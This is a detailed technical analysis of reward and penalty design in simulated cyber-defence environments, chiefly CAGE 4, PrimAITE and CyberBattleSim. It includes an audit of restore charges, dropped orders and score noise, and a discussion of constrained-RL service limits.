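5 × (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1) = 3.3 points.

An active mission therefore makes the average penalty for the restore five times as large, although the penalty for failed local work rises tenfold, because failed service requests lose 1 point each outside the mission and nothing during it. The actual penalty during the mission depends on how often the user would have attempted local work in those five steps. The restore loses nothing in the 13% of cases with no attempts, and 50 points if there would have been an attempt in every step.

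The same calculation for the other defended zones gives these expected losses per restore:

| Host in | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Restricted Zone A | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Operational Zone A | 3.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Restricted Zone B | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Operational Zone B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

These figures cover only the user of the restored host. If the host is a server, other users' requests to it may also fail. With zones of average size, a server receives about one request per step, so a restore could add around five failed requests.

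An attacker can also do more damage during a mission. According to Rice and colleagues, once the scripted attacker has root access and has finished exploring, it is equally likely to disrupt an operational service or to degrade the host's services. Either action takes two steps, so an attacker that stayed on one host would complete a disruption every four steps on average. The defender would then lose an average of 0.25 points per step outside the mission and 2.5 during it. With 20 steps left and γ at 0.99, as for the three-host firm, restoring the host is worthwhile when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.73 outside the mission and 0.37 during it. The defender should therefore act on weaker evidence during the mission, even though the penalty for each restore is five times as large. Counting work lost to degraded services and the risk of spread would lower both thresholds, while counting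 the attacker's visits to other hosts would raise them.

The best time to restore a host that may be compromised is just before the mission starts, when the penalty is 3.3 points instead of 16.7 and the restore still protects the mission. IT departments schedule maintenance for the same reason. A defender cannot learn this timing if each action carries a fixed penalty.

All of this assumes that a restore stops the user from working for the full five steps. TTCP gives a restore in progress as an example of why a host might be unavailable, and Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, also describe a restore as taking the host out of operation for a while. But the code's documentation gives some reason to doubt this. It says that local work in CAGE Challenge's *GreenLocalWork* can fail because the attacker has made the host's service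 unreliable or because the host has no services, and it doesn't list a restore in progress as a reason. Rice and colleagues treat the host as wiped only when the restore completes, and they found an unlisted deduction of 1 point per restore, which a note in the code describes as a flat penalty for downtime. Such a deduction would be strange if the penalties for users' lost work already covered the downtime.

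If users can keep working until the wipe, the defender loses little more reward for a restore during a mission than for one at any other time, so it has no reason to restore earlier. One could settle the question by running the gym with no attacker, restoring one host repeatedly, and counting its user's failures.

### The price of blocking traffic

In CAGE 4, defenders who block traffic between two zones lose points only when a user needs the blocked connection, so they lose more the longer the block lasts and the busier the connection is. CAGE Challenge's *Control Traffic Between Zones* calls blocking "a risky move" for this reason. Yawning Titan, by contrast, applies a one-off penalty when the defender isolates a host.

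In Phase 1, a defender of Restricted Zone A might want to block the contractor's network, since the attack starts there. Under CAGE Challenge's *access service*, users pick a server at random from the zones that the current rules allow. Excluding the internet, contractor users can reach six zones, so about one request in six goes to Restricted Zone A. With ten users, the block causes 0.56 failed requests per step, at 5 points each. Users in Restricted Zone A can reach seven zones, and they lose 0.48 requests per step to the contractor's servers, at 3 points each. The block therefore loses about 4.2 points per step, more than the expected loss from an entire restore at headquarters. This calculation assigns each failure to the user's zone, as TTCP's description suggests. Assigning it to the server's zone gives a total of 4.0.

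When Phase 2A begins, the same block incurs no penalty because the rules now forbid the connection and the simulated users stop trying to use it. A defender can close every forbidden connection without losing a point. The tables also contain no penalty for leaving one open, so the rules affect the score only if the attacker exploits an open connection.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) points out that the reward includes penalties from the contractor's network, which no agent can defend, and argues that these penalties should not affect training. That is reasonable for the damage the attacker does there, but not for contractor users' failed requests in Phase 1, because the defenders' own blocks can cause those failures.

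Blocking also leaves the attacker a way in through phishing emails. By default, each piece of local work has a 1% chance of opening one, which can give the attacker a foothold on the host. With ten users in each zone, this would happen about once every 30 steps per zone, or about 117 times across the seven defended zones in a 500-step episode. CAGE Challenge describes it as rare, which is true only for a single user. Even a completely isolated zone therefore needs a defender that can find and remove intruders.

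The penalty of 0 for failed service access in an active operational zone is harder to explain. The zone should have no outside connections during its mission, and once the rules cut it off, its users contact only servers inside it. The designers may have chosen 0 because they expected requests to other zones to fail, but users there don't make such requests. Requests within the zone can still fail if the attacker stops a server or a defender restores it. A zone may have only one server, and if it goes down in the middle of the mission, every request from the zone's other users fails without affecting the score. The penalty for restoring that server is therefore no larger than the penalty for restoring one user's machine.

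### Judgements in the tables

During a mission, CAGE 4 deducts 10 points when a user's local work fails in the operational zone, ten times the penalty for a failure elsewhere. The penalty is the same whoever caused the failure, which removes CAGE 2's tenfold gap between hostile and defensive interruptions. CAGE 4 also deducts 10 points when the attacker disrupts the zone's operational service, and TTCP does not explain why one interrupted user should count as much as a disrupted military service.

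The tables don't always follow the priorities that TTCP sets for the defenders. The first priority is to keep critical infrastructure running so that sensitive operations can continue, and the second is to support day-to-day work on enterprise servers. Yet in Phase 1 a disruption loses 3 points at headquarters and only 1 in an operational zone. TTCP also writes that users in mission-critical zones generate higher penalties while their mission is active. This is true for local work, but the penalty for service access falls from 3 to 1 in the restricted zone and from 1 to 0 in the operational zone. As a result, restoring a host in Restricted Zone A loses 5.0 points once its mission starts, down from 6.7.

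The two restricted zones also have different penalties when their missions are inactive. Restricted Zone B has penalties of 1, 1 and 1 while the mission of network A is active, and Restricted Zone A has penalties of 1, 3 and 3 while the mission of network B is active. Nothing in the network accounts for the difference, since TTCP's description gives all inactive missions the same low priority and the connection rules for the two phases mirror each other exactly. Neither set matches the Phase 1 values (1, 3 and 1), so the inactive zones do not simply keep their earlier penalties. The difference could be a deliberate but undocumented choice, or a mistake in the table.

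Whatever its origin, the difference affects what the defenders should learn. Restoring a host in the inactive restricted zone loses 6.7 points in Phase 2B but 3.3 in Phase 2A, and the penalty for a disruption there is three times as large in Phase 2B. Separate agents defend the two zones, so a researcher who found that one restored hosts less often than the other might wrongly attribute this to training rather than to the penalties.

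The contractor's row is even stranger. The base controls its drones through this network, and a failed request there carries a 5-point penalty in Phase 1, the largest for lost work in that phase. The whole row drops to 0 in both mission phases, when the drones presumably matter most. If the reason is that nobody can defend this network, the Phase 1 penalties should be 0 as well.

Hicks and colleagues recommend specifying a network's operational and business requirements, and the assets to protect, before building the simulator. CAGE 4 has a list of priorities and a table of numbers, but no published explanation of how the numbers follow from the priorities.

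### One shared score for five defenders

All five defenders receive the same reward, so each loses points for failures in zones it cannot influence. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues tested two alternatives in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*. The first based each defender's reward on its own actions and its own part of the network. The second combined this individual reward with a scaled version of the shared one. They expected the change to help defenders see the results of their own decisions.

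Averaged over five training runs, defenders with the shared reward learned faster and finished with clearly better scores than those with individual rewards. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that the individual rewards gave too little feedback, especially to defenders with few responsibilities. The harm from blocking may be another reason to keep a shared reward. Closing a connection stops users on both sides of it, but a reward that covers only the defender's own zone leaves out the harm to users on the other side. In the Phase 1 example, the defender of Restricted Zone A would lose 1.4 points per step for the block instead of 4.2.

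Rigoni and colleagues also examined the trained defenders' most frequent actions. The defenders tended to respond more strongly once the attacker had access to a host, which fits a reward based on disruption. But they often kept analysing hosts where the attacker already had root access, and the researchers judged the policies unsuitable for real networks. Changing the reward scheme made little difference to this behaviour.

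### PrimAITE: weighted components

PrimAITE (the Primary-level AI Training Environment) also includes simulated users. According to *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency* (2024), the defence company QinetiQ developed it in a British research programme on autonomous cyber defence. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes it as a more detailed simulator than Yawning Titan, with background users who follow a "pattern of life" and more realistic attack techniques. The attacker can damage hosts or stop users' traffic, and the defender's responses include repairing a host and setting up a firewall.

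The reward in PrimAITE is a weighted sum of components. One depends on the integrity of a file, such as a database, and others deduct points when a user's request for a web page or a database fails. The deductions for failed requests penalise downtime, much like CAGE 4's penalty for failed service access. The file component has no counterpart in CAGE 4. It is closer to a compromise penalty, because it depends on the file's state whether or not anybody tries to open it.

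Suppose an attacker corrupts the customer records on the three-host firm's file server overnight, when nobody is working. A reward based only on users' failures stays at 0 until the first employee opens the records in the morning, and discounting gives that later loss very little weight. A file component penalises the damage from the moment it happens. If the firm sets that penalty at 2 points per step and the penalty for a failed request at 1 point, a repair that interrupts six requests is worthwhile if the damage would otherwise last more than three steps.

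Setting the weights on such components takes the same kind of judgement as setting the values in CAGE 4's tables. A high weight on the file favours quick repairs that interrupt people, while a high weight on requests favours waiting until they have finished. CAGE 4 distinguishes between zones and phases but treats all local work in a zone alike. PrimAITE lets the designer single out one database as important, but the designer then has to decide how much weight to give it relative to failed web requests.

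Neither approach penalises data theft. If an attacker copies the customer records, the file stays intact and every request still works, so neither the file component nor the penalty for users' failed requests would change.

### Whose work counts, and what a delay costs

The users in CAGE 4 are all insiders. TTCP lists access to public services as the defenders' third priority, but the internet's row in the tables is all zeros, and the scenario has no members of the public trying to use those services. If the attacker takes down a public website, the score falls only for the disruption itself or for its effect on the base's own staff. An equivalent reward for the three-host firm would count employees who could not open a file but not customers who could not buy, even though the firm's income depends on customers reaching the order server.

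Within a zone, every user is also equally important and equally busy. Servers and laptops alike have a simulated user, and no user has a deadline. Because each user's activity is random from step to step, there are no nights, weekends or quiet periods in which a restore would do less harm. The defenders could not detect such a period anyway, because the standard observation includes the phase, the state of the firewalls and two alert bits for each host, but not whether anyone is using the host. An operator of a real network can often see who is logged in and ask them to save their work.

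The reward also cannot represent delay. Each attempt succeeds or fails immediately, and a user who fails never catches up. In practice, much interrupted work is only delayed. If four out of five interrupted tasks in an active operational zone could wait until the host came back, the work lost in a restore would be worth 3.3 points, the same as in a zone with no active mission, instead of 16.7. For other work, such as guiding a drone, a delay of a few steps could be worse than the table implies.

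The penalties also add up linearly. If ten hosts each go down for five steps, the defender loses the same expected number of points whether they go down one after another or all at once, as long as their users' work is independent. An office can usually manage when one person at a time is unable to work, but it may have to close if everyone stops together. Andrew and colleagues' exponent of 1.5 in Yawning Titan captures this kind of escalation for intrusions. CAGE 4 has nothing similar for outages, so a defender has no reason to stagger the interruptions it causes.

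## An audit of CAGE 4 scores: the unlisted charge for restores

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit that measured how much of a CAGE 4 score comes from the 1-point charge for restores, which TTCP's penalty tables omit. For one of the best-known defenders, the charge made up 41% of the points lost. They also found that the software deducts the point for restore orders that it never carries out.

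### The two defenders

The audit covers two trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL. KEEP comes from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It represents the network as a graph of hosts and connections, and finished fifth of 14 in the challenge. H-MARL comes from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. In the audited version, a fixed rule decides whether to investigate or recover hosts, and trained policies then choose the host and the exact action. Its score, published after the challenge, would have placed third. Later papers use these two as baselines because their authors released code and trained neural networks, which none of the four teams ahead of KEEP did.

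Rice and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the published results. KEEP averaged −191.3 over four runs, compared with −193.7 on the leaderboard, and H-MARL averaged −131.3, compared with −129.5 in the H-MARL paper. For the main comparison, each defender played 100 episodes of 500 steps against the standard scripted attacker, using the same 100 random starting conditions. KEEP scored −187.3 and H-MARL −136.4.

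### One point for every restore

Some sources did mention the charge. The H-MARL paper mentions a penalty for "a costly action like Restore machine" but refers readers to the challenge's description for the values, and that description omits the charge. The KEEP paper lists a cost of 1 for restoring in an appendix table on the CAGE gyms, but its account of the CAGE 4 reward mentions only users' lost work. In 2024 a participant reported that restoring was the only defensive action with a cost. According to Rice and colleagues, the maintainers replied that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make it impossible to compare defenders after the challenge. The audit used a version from October 2025, whose reward tables still omitted the charge.

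CAGE 2 has the same charge of 1 point, so it may have carried over from the older gym, though nobody has confirmed this.

Since each restore order costs 1 point, the number of orders equals the points lost to the charge:

| Per episode | KEEP | H-MARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 187.3 | 136.4 | 50.9 |
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| All other losses | 109.9 | 99.2 | 10.6 |
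| Charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% | |

### Whether the charge counts downtime twice

TTCP's description of the reward implies that the defenders already lose points for the work that users miss during a restore. If so, a further penalty for downtime counts the same interruption twice. The overlap would be relatively small in an active operational zone, where defenders lose an average of 16.7 points for five steps of missed work. At headquarters, where the average is 3.3 points, the further penalty would increase the points lost to a restore by almost a third.

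The audit's figures suggest that users lose very little work during a restore, so the reward hardly counts downtime twice. A five-step outage has an expected loss of at least 3.3 points in every defended zone, so the work lost during KEEP's 77 restores should have totalled at least 257 points. KEEP lost only 110 points to everything except the charge.

A stricter test comes from another of the audit's defenders, a simple rule that takes over from KEEP whenever it finds a compromised host. It ran about 114 restores per episode and lost only 78 points to everything other than the charge for restores, or 0.7 points per restore. The H-MARL paper estimates that about 60 points per episode are lost in the undefended contractor's network. If that holds here too, lost work accounts for less than 0.2 points per restore.

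The 3.3-point figure is based on the assumption that users are active in two steps out of three. A full five-step outage would fit the rule's score only if users were active in fewer than one step in seven, which is hard to reconcile with the published description of their behaviour.

Users can apparently keep working through most of a restore, so the fixed penalty accounts for nearly all the points lost to the interruption. If so, CAGE 4 has the same weakness as CAGE 2, and a defender has no reason to schedule restores before a mission begins.

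### H-MARL's lead over KEEP

KEEP's larger number of restores accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between the two defenders. The remaining 10.6 points are too few to show that H-MARL protects users better, because two runs of the same KEEP defender differed by as much as 14.9 points.

It would also be wrong to subtract the charges and call the defenders equal. The accounting does not show whether KEEP's extra restores prevented losses that would otherwise appear in the rest of its score, or whether many of them were needless. Both defenders also trained on a reward that included the charge, so both might restore more often if it were removed.

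The findings change with a more aggressive attacker called Wrecker, which Rice and colleagues wrote to concentrate on causing damage. Once it has full control of a host, it disrupts or degrades services at least 95% of the time, whereas the standard attacker spends half its moves on further exploration if it has not yet scanned the surrounding zone. Wrecker also returns more often to hosts it already controls.

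| Against Wrecker, per episode | KEEP | H-MARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,115.7 | 842.8 | 272.9 |
| Restore charge | 74.0 | 40.9 | 33.1 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 6.6% | 4.9% | |

The defenders restored hosts about as often as before, but their total losses were roughly six times as large, so the charge made up a much smaller share of the losses. H-MARL's lead grew to 273 points, of which only 33 came from the charge. This is much better evidence that H-MARL limits damage more effectively, at least against this attacker. The lead is also far larger than the noise, since the defenders' averages over six runs differed by 260 points.

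### Orders that the simulator drops but still charges for

TTCP's rules say that a defender must wait for an action to finish before it is asked for the next one. In practice, the simulator accepts an order from every defender at every step, with the following result:

1. At step 10, a defender orders a restore of a server, which keeps it busy until the end of step 14.
2. At step 12, the same defender orders a restore of a laptop. The simulator finds that an action is already in progress and discards the new order, without putting it in a queue or returning an error.
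3. The simulator adds up the cost of all the orders it received in step 12, including the discarded one, and deducts 1 point.
4. The episode's record shows that the defender slept in step 12. Nobody reading it could tell that the defender had sent an order or why it lost a point.

Any attacker on the laptop stays there. In the worst case, five defenders that each order a restore at every step lose 2,500 points per episode in charges and complete at most 500 restores.

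In April 2024, a participant asked about the dropped orders, and the maintainers replied that the simulator ignores them by design. Ignoring them is reasonable, since a technician rebuilding one machine cannot start on another. The charge for a dropped order is much harder to defend, because the order takes no host offline.

The standard observation does not tell a defender whether it is busy. A defender that relies on it would have to keep track of how long its own actions take. KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that reads the busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator and holds back new orders. Rice and colleagues switched off this check without retraining the defenders:

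| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost | Restore orders sent while busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.3 | −286.9 | 99.6 | 102.6 |
| H-MARL | −136.4 | −282.4 | 146.0 | 146.0 |

H-MARL took the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with or without the check. It protected the network equally well but lost more than twice as many points without the check. KEEP's actions changed somewhat because removing the check altered its random choices, but the extra charges account for the whole drop in its score, within the margin of error.

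Without their checks, the gap between the two defenders would shrink from 50.9 points to 4.5. H-MARL would lose more points because it would send more restore orders while busy. Most of its benchmark lead therefore depends on a few lines of code that are separate from how it chooses which hosts to restore.

### When a dropped order was needed

Rice and colleagues built their measuring tools to study what a human supervisor could add to a trained defender. In place of the human, they used a rule that was given the hosts the attacker held and ordered restores for them, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. In the episodes against Wrecker, when the rule issued orders without checking whether the defender was busy, the simulator carried out only 60% of its orders to KEEP and 36% of its orders to H-MARL.

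Sending the orders only to free defenders improved the scores by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. The charge accounts for only 12 of those points for KEEP and 21 for H-MARL. The rest came from a real difference in the defence. When an order went to a busy defender, the attacker stayed on the host that was meant to be cleaned, and the rule issued no further order for another 32 steps.

Against the standard attacker, the rule's orders made KEEP's score about 13 points worse when they didn't take the busy signal into account and about 13 points better when they did. Both differences are close to the noise level, but a researcher who saw only the first result could easily conclude that supervision does more harm than good.

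The same thing can happen to defenders that send orders constantly. Castro and colleagues gave their language-model defender no option to sleep because they wanted it to stay active. In one episode, about a fifth of the decisions they analysed belonged to a group in which the defender ordered an analysis while it was still installing a decoy. The simulator would have dropped such orders without a charge, since only restores have one.

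### Training with and without the check

The check also affects what a defender learns. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch four times with the check and four times without it, after repairing faults in the published training code. One fault had made every training episode start from the same network layout. The table gives average scores during training, and each update uses five episodes. For a fair comparison, the team scored both versions with the check on.

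| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without it | Pairs in which the check led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,211 | −998 | 0 of 4 |
| 200 | −718 | −864 | 4 of 4 |
| 300 | −539 | −704 | 4 of 4 |
| 400 | −458 | −708 | 4 of 4 |

The defenders trained without the check improved faster at first but soon fell behind. After 400 updates, when run with the check off, they still sent 152 restore orders per episode while busy. They could not see that they were busy, so the obvious way to reduce the charges for these orders was to order fewer restores overall, including useful ones.

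That may explain why they fell behind, but the check also changes several other things. With the check on, KEEP's training code skips the steps in which a defender is busy and credits any reward from those steps to the defender's next decision instead of the one that caused it. Without the check, every step counts as a separate decision with its own reward. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters most. There were also only four training pairs, and all four would point the same way by chance one time in eight.

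The team continued three of the runs that included the check until they reached 2,000 updates, about where improvement stops according to a comment in the code. The runs finished at −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the published KEEP. The same training recipe can reach the published score or miss it by about 125 points, so researchers who retrain KEEP only once as a baseline might beat it just because that run went badly.

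### More accurate restores, a far worse score

The rule that takes over from KEEP shows how misleading a score can be. At each step, it checks the simulator's record of compromised hosts, which no real defender would have. If the attacker holds a host in a defender's area, the rule orders a restore. Otherwise, KEEP acts as usual. The rule can order a restore at every step, unlike the supervisor with the 32-step gap.

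Rice and colleagues ran it in two ways, first sending orders whether or not the defender was busy, and then only when it was free:

| Per episode | KEEP alone | Rule, orders at any time | Rule, orders only when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores that hit a compromised host | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 441.9 | 114.4 |
| All other losses | 109.9 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Score | −187.3 | −520.3 | −192.8 |

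The two versions of the rule carried out identical actions in all 100 episodes. Their scores differ by 327 points because the simulator charged for orders that it dropped. The version that sent orders at any time beat KEEP in only one of 100 episodes, although its restores were more accurate and its other losses were lower.

When the rule waited for free defenders, it scored about the same as KEEP. It ran 37 more restores per episode and reduced other losses by 31 points, so each extra restore saved about 0.85 points and incurred a charge of 1. The rule would beat KEEP by about 13 points if the charge were 0.5, and lose by about 42 if it were 2. These figures assume that neither defender would change its behaviour, and the saving per restore is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points. Even so, the choice between the two depends on the size of the charge, which nobody has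 justified.

### Reading precision, count and score together

Restore precision is the share of restores that hit a compromised host. On its own, it can make a nearly useless defender look excellent, because a defender that restores one obviously infected machine and ignores the rest has a precision of 100%. A low restore count is also misleading on its own, because a defender that does nothing for a whole episode makes no restores and scores −6,593.

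The score combines restores with everything else, so very different defenders can end up level. The H-MARL paper has a good example:

| Defender | Score | Recoveries on compromised hosts | Recoveries on clean hosts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL with a trained master policy | −181.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 61% |
| Ordinary PPO defenders | −180.0 | 10.5 | 28.0 | 27% |

The paper counts both restores and removals as recoveries. One of these two defenders disturbs clean hosts more than seven times as often as the other, a large difference to an operator, but their scores differ by less than 2 points. The ordinary defenders also cleaned more compromised hosts, which precision alone would not show.

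The precision of KEEP's restores depends on which restores count as correct. Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of them hit a host that the attacker held. That is much better than chance, as the attacker held a defended host only 18.9% of the time, but about 42 restores per episode still interrupted clean hosts. If a restore counts as correct whenever the defender had observed an unresolved alert on the host, precision rises to 71.6%, partly because ordinary users trigger false alerts. This higher figure measures how reasonable the restores were given what KEEP could observe, rather than how many were necessary.

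The H-MARL paper reports about 8 recoveries per episode for the version in the audit, while Rice and colleagues counted 37 restores alone. The figure of 8 may be an average per defender, which would bring the total for all five to about 41, but the paper does not say so.

### Noise in a single score

KEEP and H-MARL assign a probability to each action and draw one at random according to those probabilities, so they do not always choose the action they rate highest. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those used for these draws, so running the same defender twice gives different scores.

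For KEEP, 89% of the variation between episodes comes from its own random choices and their consequences, and 11% from some networks being harder to defend. Its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points against the standard attacker and 32 against Wrecker. First and second place on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. If their scores were as noisy as KEEP's, it would take about 1,400 episodes per entry to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

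Removing the randomness is not a simple solution, because KEEP's score fell from −187 to −552 when it always chose its highest-rated action. A paper that does not state how actions were chosen could therefore report either number for the same trained network.

### Proposed fixes and the maintainers' position

Rice and colleagues recommend that the simulator return an error when it receives an order for a busy defender, charge only for orders it accepts, and include the busy signal in the standard observation. They also recommend that TTCP add the restore charge to the reward tables, and that the evaluation script fix all the random numbers and record the reward and the true state of the network at every step.

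They ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose:

- the exact trained network and code;
- how the defender chose its actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes and what the reported spread measures;
- what the score or precision counts, and on which scenario;
- the attacker;
- whether action counts refer to orders or to completed actions, with both figures for restores.

None of the five published comparisons that Rice and colleagues examined fully met even the first four requirements. One, a 2026 paper on a defender called HC-MARL, shows why restore counts are useful. It reports about 230 restores per episode in one table and a score of −146.2 in another. With a charge of 1 point per restore, that score would be impossible after so many restores. Either the score leaves out the charge, which can happen if the simulator runs the defenders itself, or the defender restored far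 less often in the scored episodes. Rice and colleagues had not asked the paper's authors which is right.

Neither the maintainers nor the KEEP and H-MARL teams appear to have responded publicly to the audit. The maintainers' concern in 2024 about comparing old and new scores is a fair objection to removing the charge altogether, but a much weaker one to the proposed changes. Charging only for accepted orders would not change KEEP's or H-MARL's scores, because neither sends orders while busy, and correcting the reward tables would not affect any score. None of the proposals addresses whether 1 point is a sensible charge for a restore.

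### Limits of the audit

The audit covers one gym and two trained defenders, and its supervisors were scripts that were always given the attacker's exact position. A human supervisor would make mistakes that these scripts cannot. Wrecker is only one of many possible aggressive attackers, and the team set its behaviour by hand.

The largest gap is that Rice and colleagues did not test a defender built on the standard observation and designed without the checks. They only switched off the checks in defenders that normally have them. A defender designed without them might have learned to count the steps its own actions take, or it might have lost points for hundreds of dropped orders. The challenge's records do not show which, so nobody can tell from the leaderboard how many other entries lost points this way.

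## Service limits and separate objectives instead of one weighted sum

In CAGE 4, a penalty for restoring a host can determine which of two defenders scores better, even when nobody has justified the size of that penalty. Some designs avoid fixing the relative weight of security and downtime in advance. With a service limit, the organisation sets the most downtime it will accept, and the defender maximises security within that limit. A multi-objective design scores security and service separately, trains several defenders, and lets the owner choose among them after seeing both scores for each.

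### CyberBattleSim: a minimum level of service

Microsoft released the CyberBattleSim gym in April 2021 with the announcement *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models*. The gym simulates the part of an attack after the first break-in, when the attacker moves from machine to machine through vulnerabilities that the designers planted.

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the defender that came with the original release of CyberBattleSim. This defender does not learn. It picks a machine at random and tries to restore (reimage) it, with a set probability of success. It also has to keep the network above a minimum level of availability, so it cannot shut the attacker out by restoring every machine at once.

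C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders* describes a later extension of the gym in which a restored machine stays offline for a set number of steps. If the attacker had already established persistence, a foothold that survives the rebuild, it regains control when the machine comes back, and the defender has used up some of the permitted downtime without removing the attacker.

Kunz and colleagues replaced the fixed defender with one that learns. It protects ten machines and can restore a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. At each step, its reward is the negative of the attacker's latest reward, so it loses nothing for downtime as long as availability stays at 60% or more. If availability falls below that, the defender loses 5,000 points and the episode ends.

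A limit of this kind restricts how many machines are offline at once, but it can still allow constant restoring. Suppose availability is the share of the ten machines that are running, and each restore takes a machine offline for four steps. A defender that restores a different machine at every step never has more than four offline, which is exactly the limit. If restores took five steps, the same policy would break the limit at the fifth restore. The limit does give the defender a reason to stagger its interruptions, which CAGE 4 does not.

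### The penalty for breaking the limit

The 5,000-point penalty is still part of the same reward as the attacker's progress, but it is so large that it acts almost like a ban. An attacker on an undefended network scored about 320 over a full 2,000-step episode, so one penalty is more than 15 times as large as the loss from an unopposed attack.

The penalty has to be large because a breach ends the episode and so prevents any further losses. The trained defenders lost roughly 100 points or more over a full episode, so with a penalty of only 50, a defender would score better by breaking the limit at once than by defending the network. The size of the penalty also determines how much risk of a breach is acceptable. At 5,000 points, a policy that reduced the attacker's score by a further 200 would be worthwhile even if it broke the limit in almost one episode in 25.

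Ending the episode when the defender breaks the service limit also distorts the attacker's score. A trained attacker scored only 73 against a defender that acted at random, because the defender broke the limit after 140 steps on average and the attacker received no bonus for the breach. The same attacker scored 138 against a trained defender that had learned to respect the limit. Judged by the attacker's score alone, the random defender looks better, although it took down more than 40% of the network's service and, on a real network, the intruder would still be there.

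The early endings caused more trouble when Kunz and colleagues trained the attacker and the defender together. The inexperienced defender kept breaking the limit, which sent the attacker back to the start each time. By the time the defender had learned to stay within the limit, the attacker was too far behind to recover. It scored 6 points even on an undefended network, while a random attacker scored 61 in 140 steps against a random defender.

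The team then kept the penalty but let the episode continue after a breach. The jointly trained attacker now scored 96 against its defender and 310 on an undefended network. A later table in the same paper gives only 118 for what appears to be the same undefended test, so it is unclear how fully the change solved the problem. A service limit therefore needs a rule for what happens after a breach, and that rule can affect training as much as the limit does.

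### A cap on downtime and the price it implies

Constrained reinforcement learning gives such limits a general form. The defender looks for the policy π with the highest expected security score S(π) whose expected downtime D(π) is no more than a cap B. A common method is to maximise

S(π) − λ·(D(π) − B)

where the multiplier λ works as a price for each unit of downtime. The algorithm starts with a price of zero and corrects it after each batch of episodes:

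λ ← max(0, λ + η·(D̂ − B))

Here D̂ is the average downtime in the batch and η is a small step size. The penalty weight on downtime rises when D̂ is above the cap and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero. Training finds this weight after the designer sets the cap.

Suppose the three-host firm can choose among three policies with these averages per episode. A host-step is one host for one step.

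| Policy | Host-steps held by the attacker | Host-steps offline |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant restoring | 60 | 20 |
| Selective restoring | 45 | 60 |
| Constant restoring | 20 | 100 |

With a cap of 60 offline host-steps, the firm would choose selective restoring. The cap doesn't penalise downtime within the limit, so if another policy used all 60 offline host-steps and had just one fewer host-step of compromise than reluctant restoring, the firm would prefer it to reluctant restoring. With a penalty of 0.5 points per offline host-step, that policy's 40 extra offline host-steps would lose 20 points to save 1.

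A cap rules out any policy that exceeds it, however large the benefit. Constant restoring would spare the firm another 25 host-steps of compromise, but it exceeds the cap. Lowering the cap from 60 to 59 would also rule out selective restoring, and the firm would have to accept 15 more host-steps of compromise. A fixed weight in a weighted sum creates no such cutoff.

### A cap on the average allows bad days

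The cap in this formula applies to average downtime, so the firm can also mix policies. If it tossed a coin before each episode to choose between reluctant and constant restoring, it would average 60 host-steps offline and 40 held by the attacker. That beats selective restoring on average, but in half the episodes the firm would have 100 host-steps of downtime, well over the cap.

The correction rule pushes training towards this mixture. Let η be 0.01, and suppose the defender always finds the best policy for the current price:

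1. At a price of 0, constant restoring is best. It exceeds the cap by 40, so the price rises to 0.4.
2. At 0.4, constant restoring is still best, and the price rises to 0.8.
3. At 0.8, reluctant restoring is best. It stays 40 below the cap, so the price falls back to 0.4.

From then on, the penalty per offline host-step alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, and the defender alternates between the two extreme policies. The two policies tie at 0.5, which is the penalty implied by the cap, because each extra offline host-step allowed would save half a host-step of compromise. A firm that stopped training at an arbitrary moment would get one of the extreme policies, since the rule never leads to selective restoring.

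This behaviour is a known property of constrained problems. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites the result that, with a single constraint, an optimal policy can be made by randomly mixing two fixed policies, each optimal at its own value of the multiplier. It also shows that, in its model of intrusion response, a threshold policy is optimal for any given multiplier. The break-even rule for restores therefore still applies, with the multiplier determined by the cap.

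### An experiment with fifty restores per episode

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) trained defenders for CAGE 4 under three limits per episode: 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert, and 20 changes to firewall rules. Each limit had its own multiplier, with a step size of 0.01. Once a limit was used up, a hard block also replaced any order that would exceed it with a permitted action or no action.

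The comparison used a version of PPO in which the five defenders share an estimate of future reward during training. The method in the last row of the table combines the limits with several other features, including extra weight on the worst episodes and a screen that predicts how an intrusion will spread.

| Defender | Restores per episode | Episodes over the limit of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
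| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Acts at random | 426 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Trained on the reward alone | 355 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with limits | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Trained with limits and added features | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

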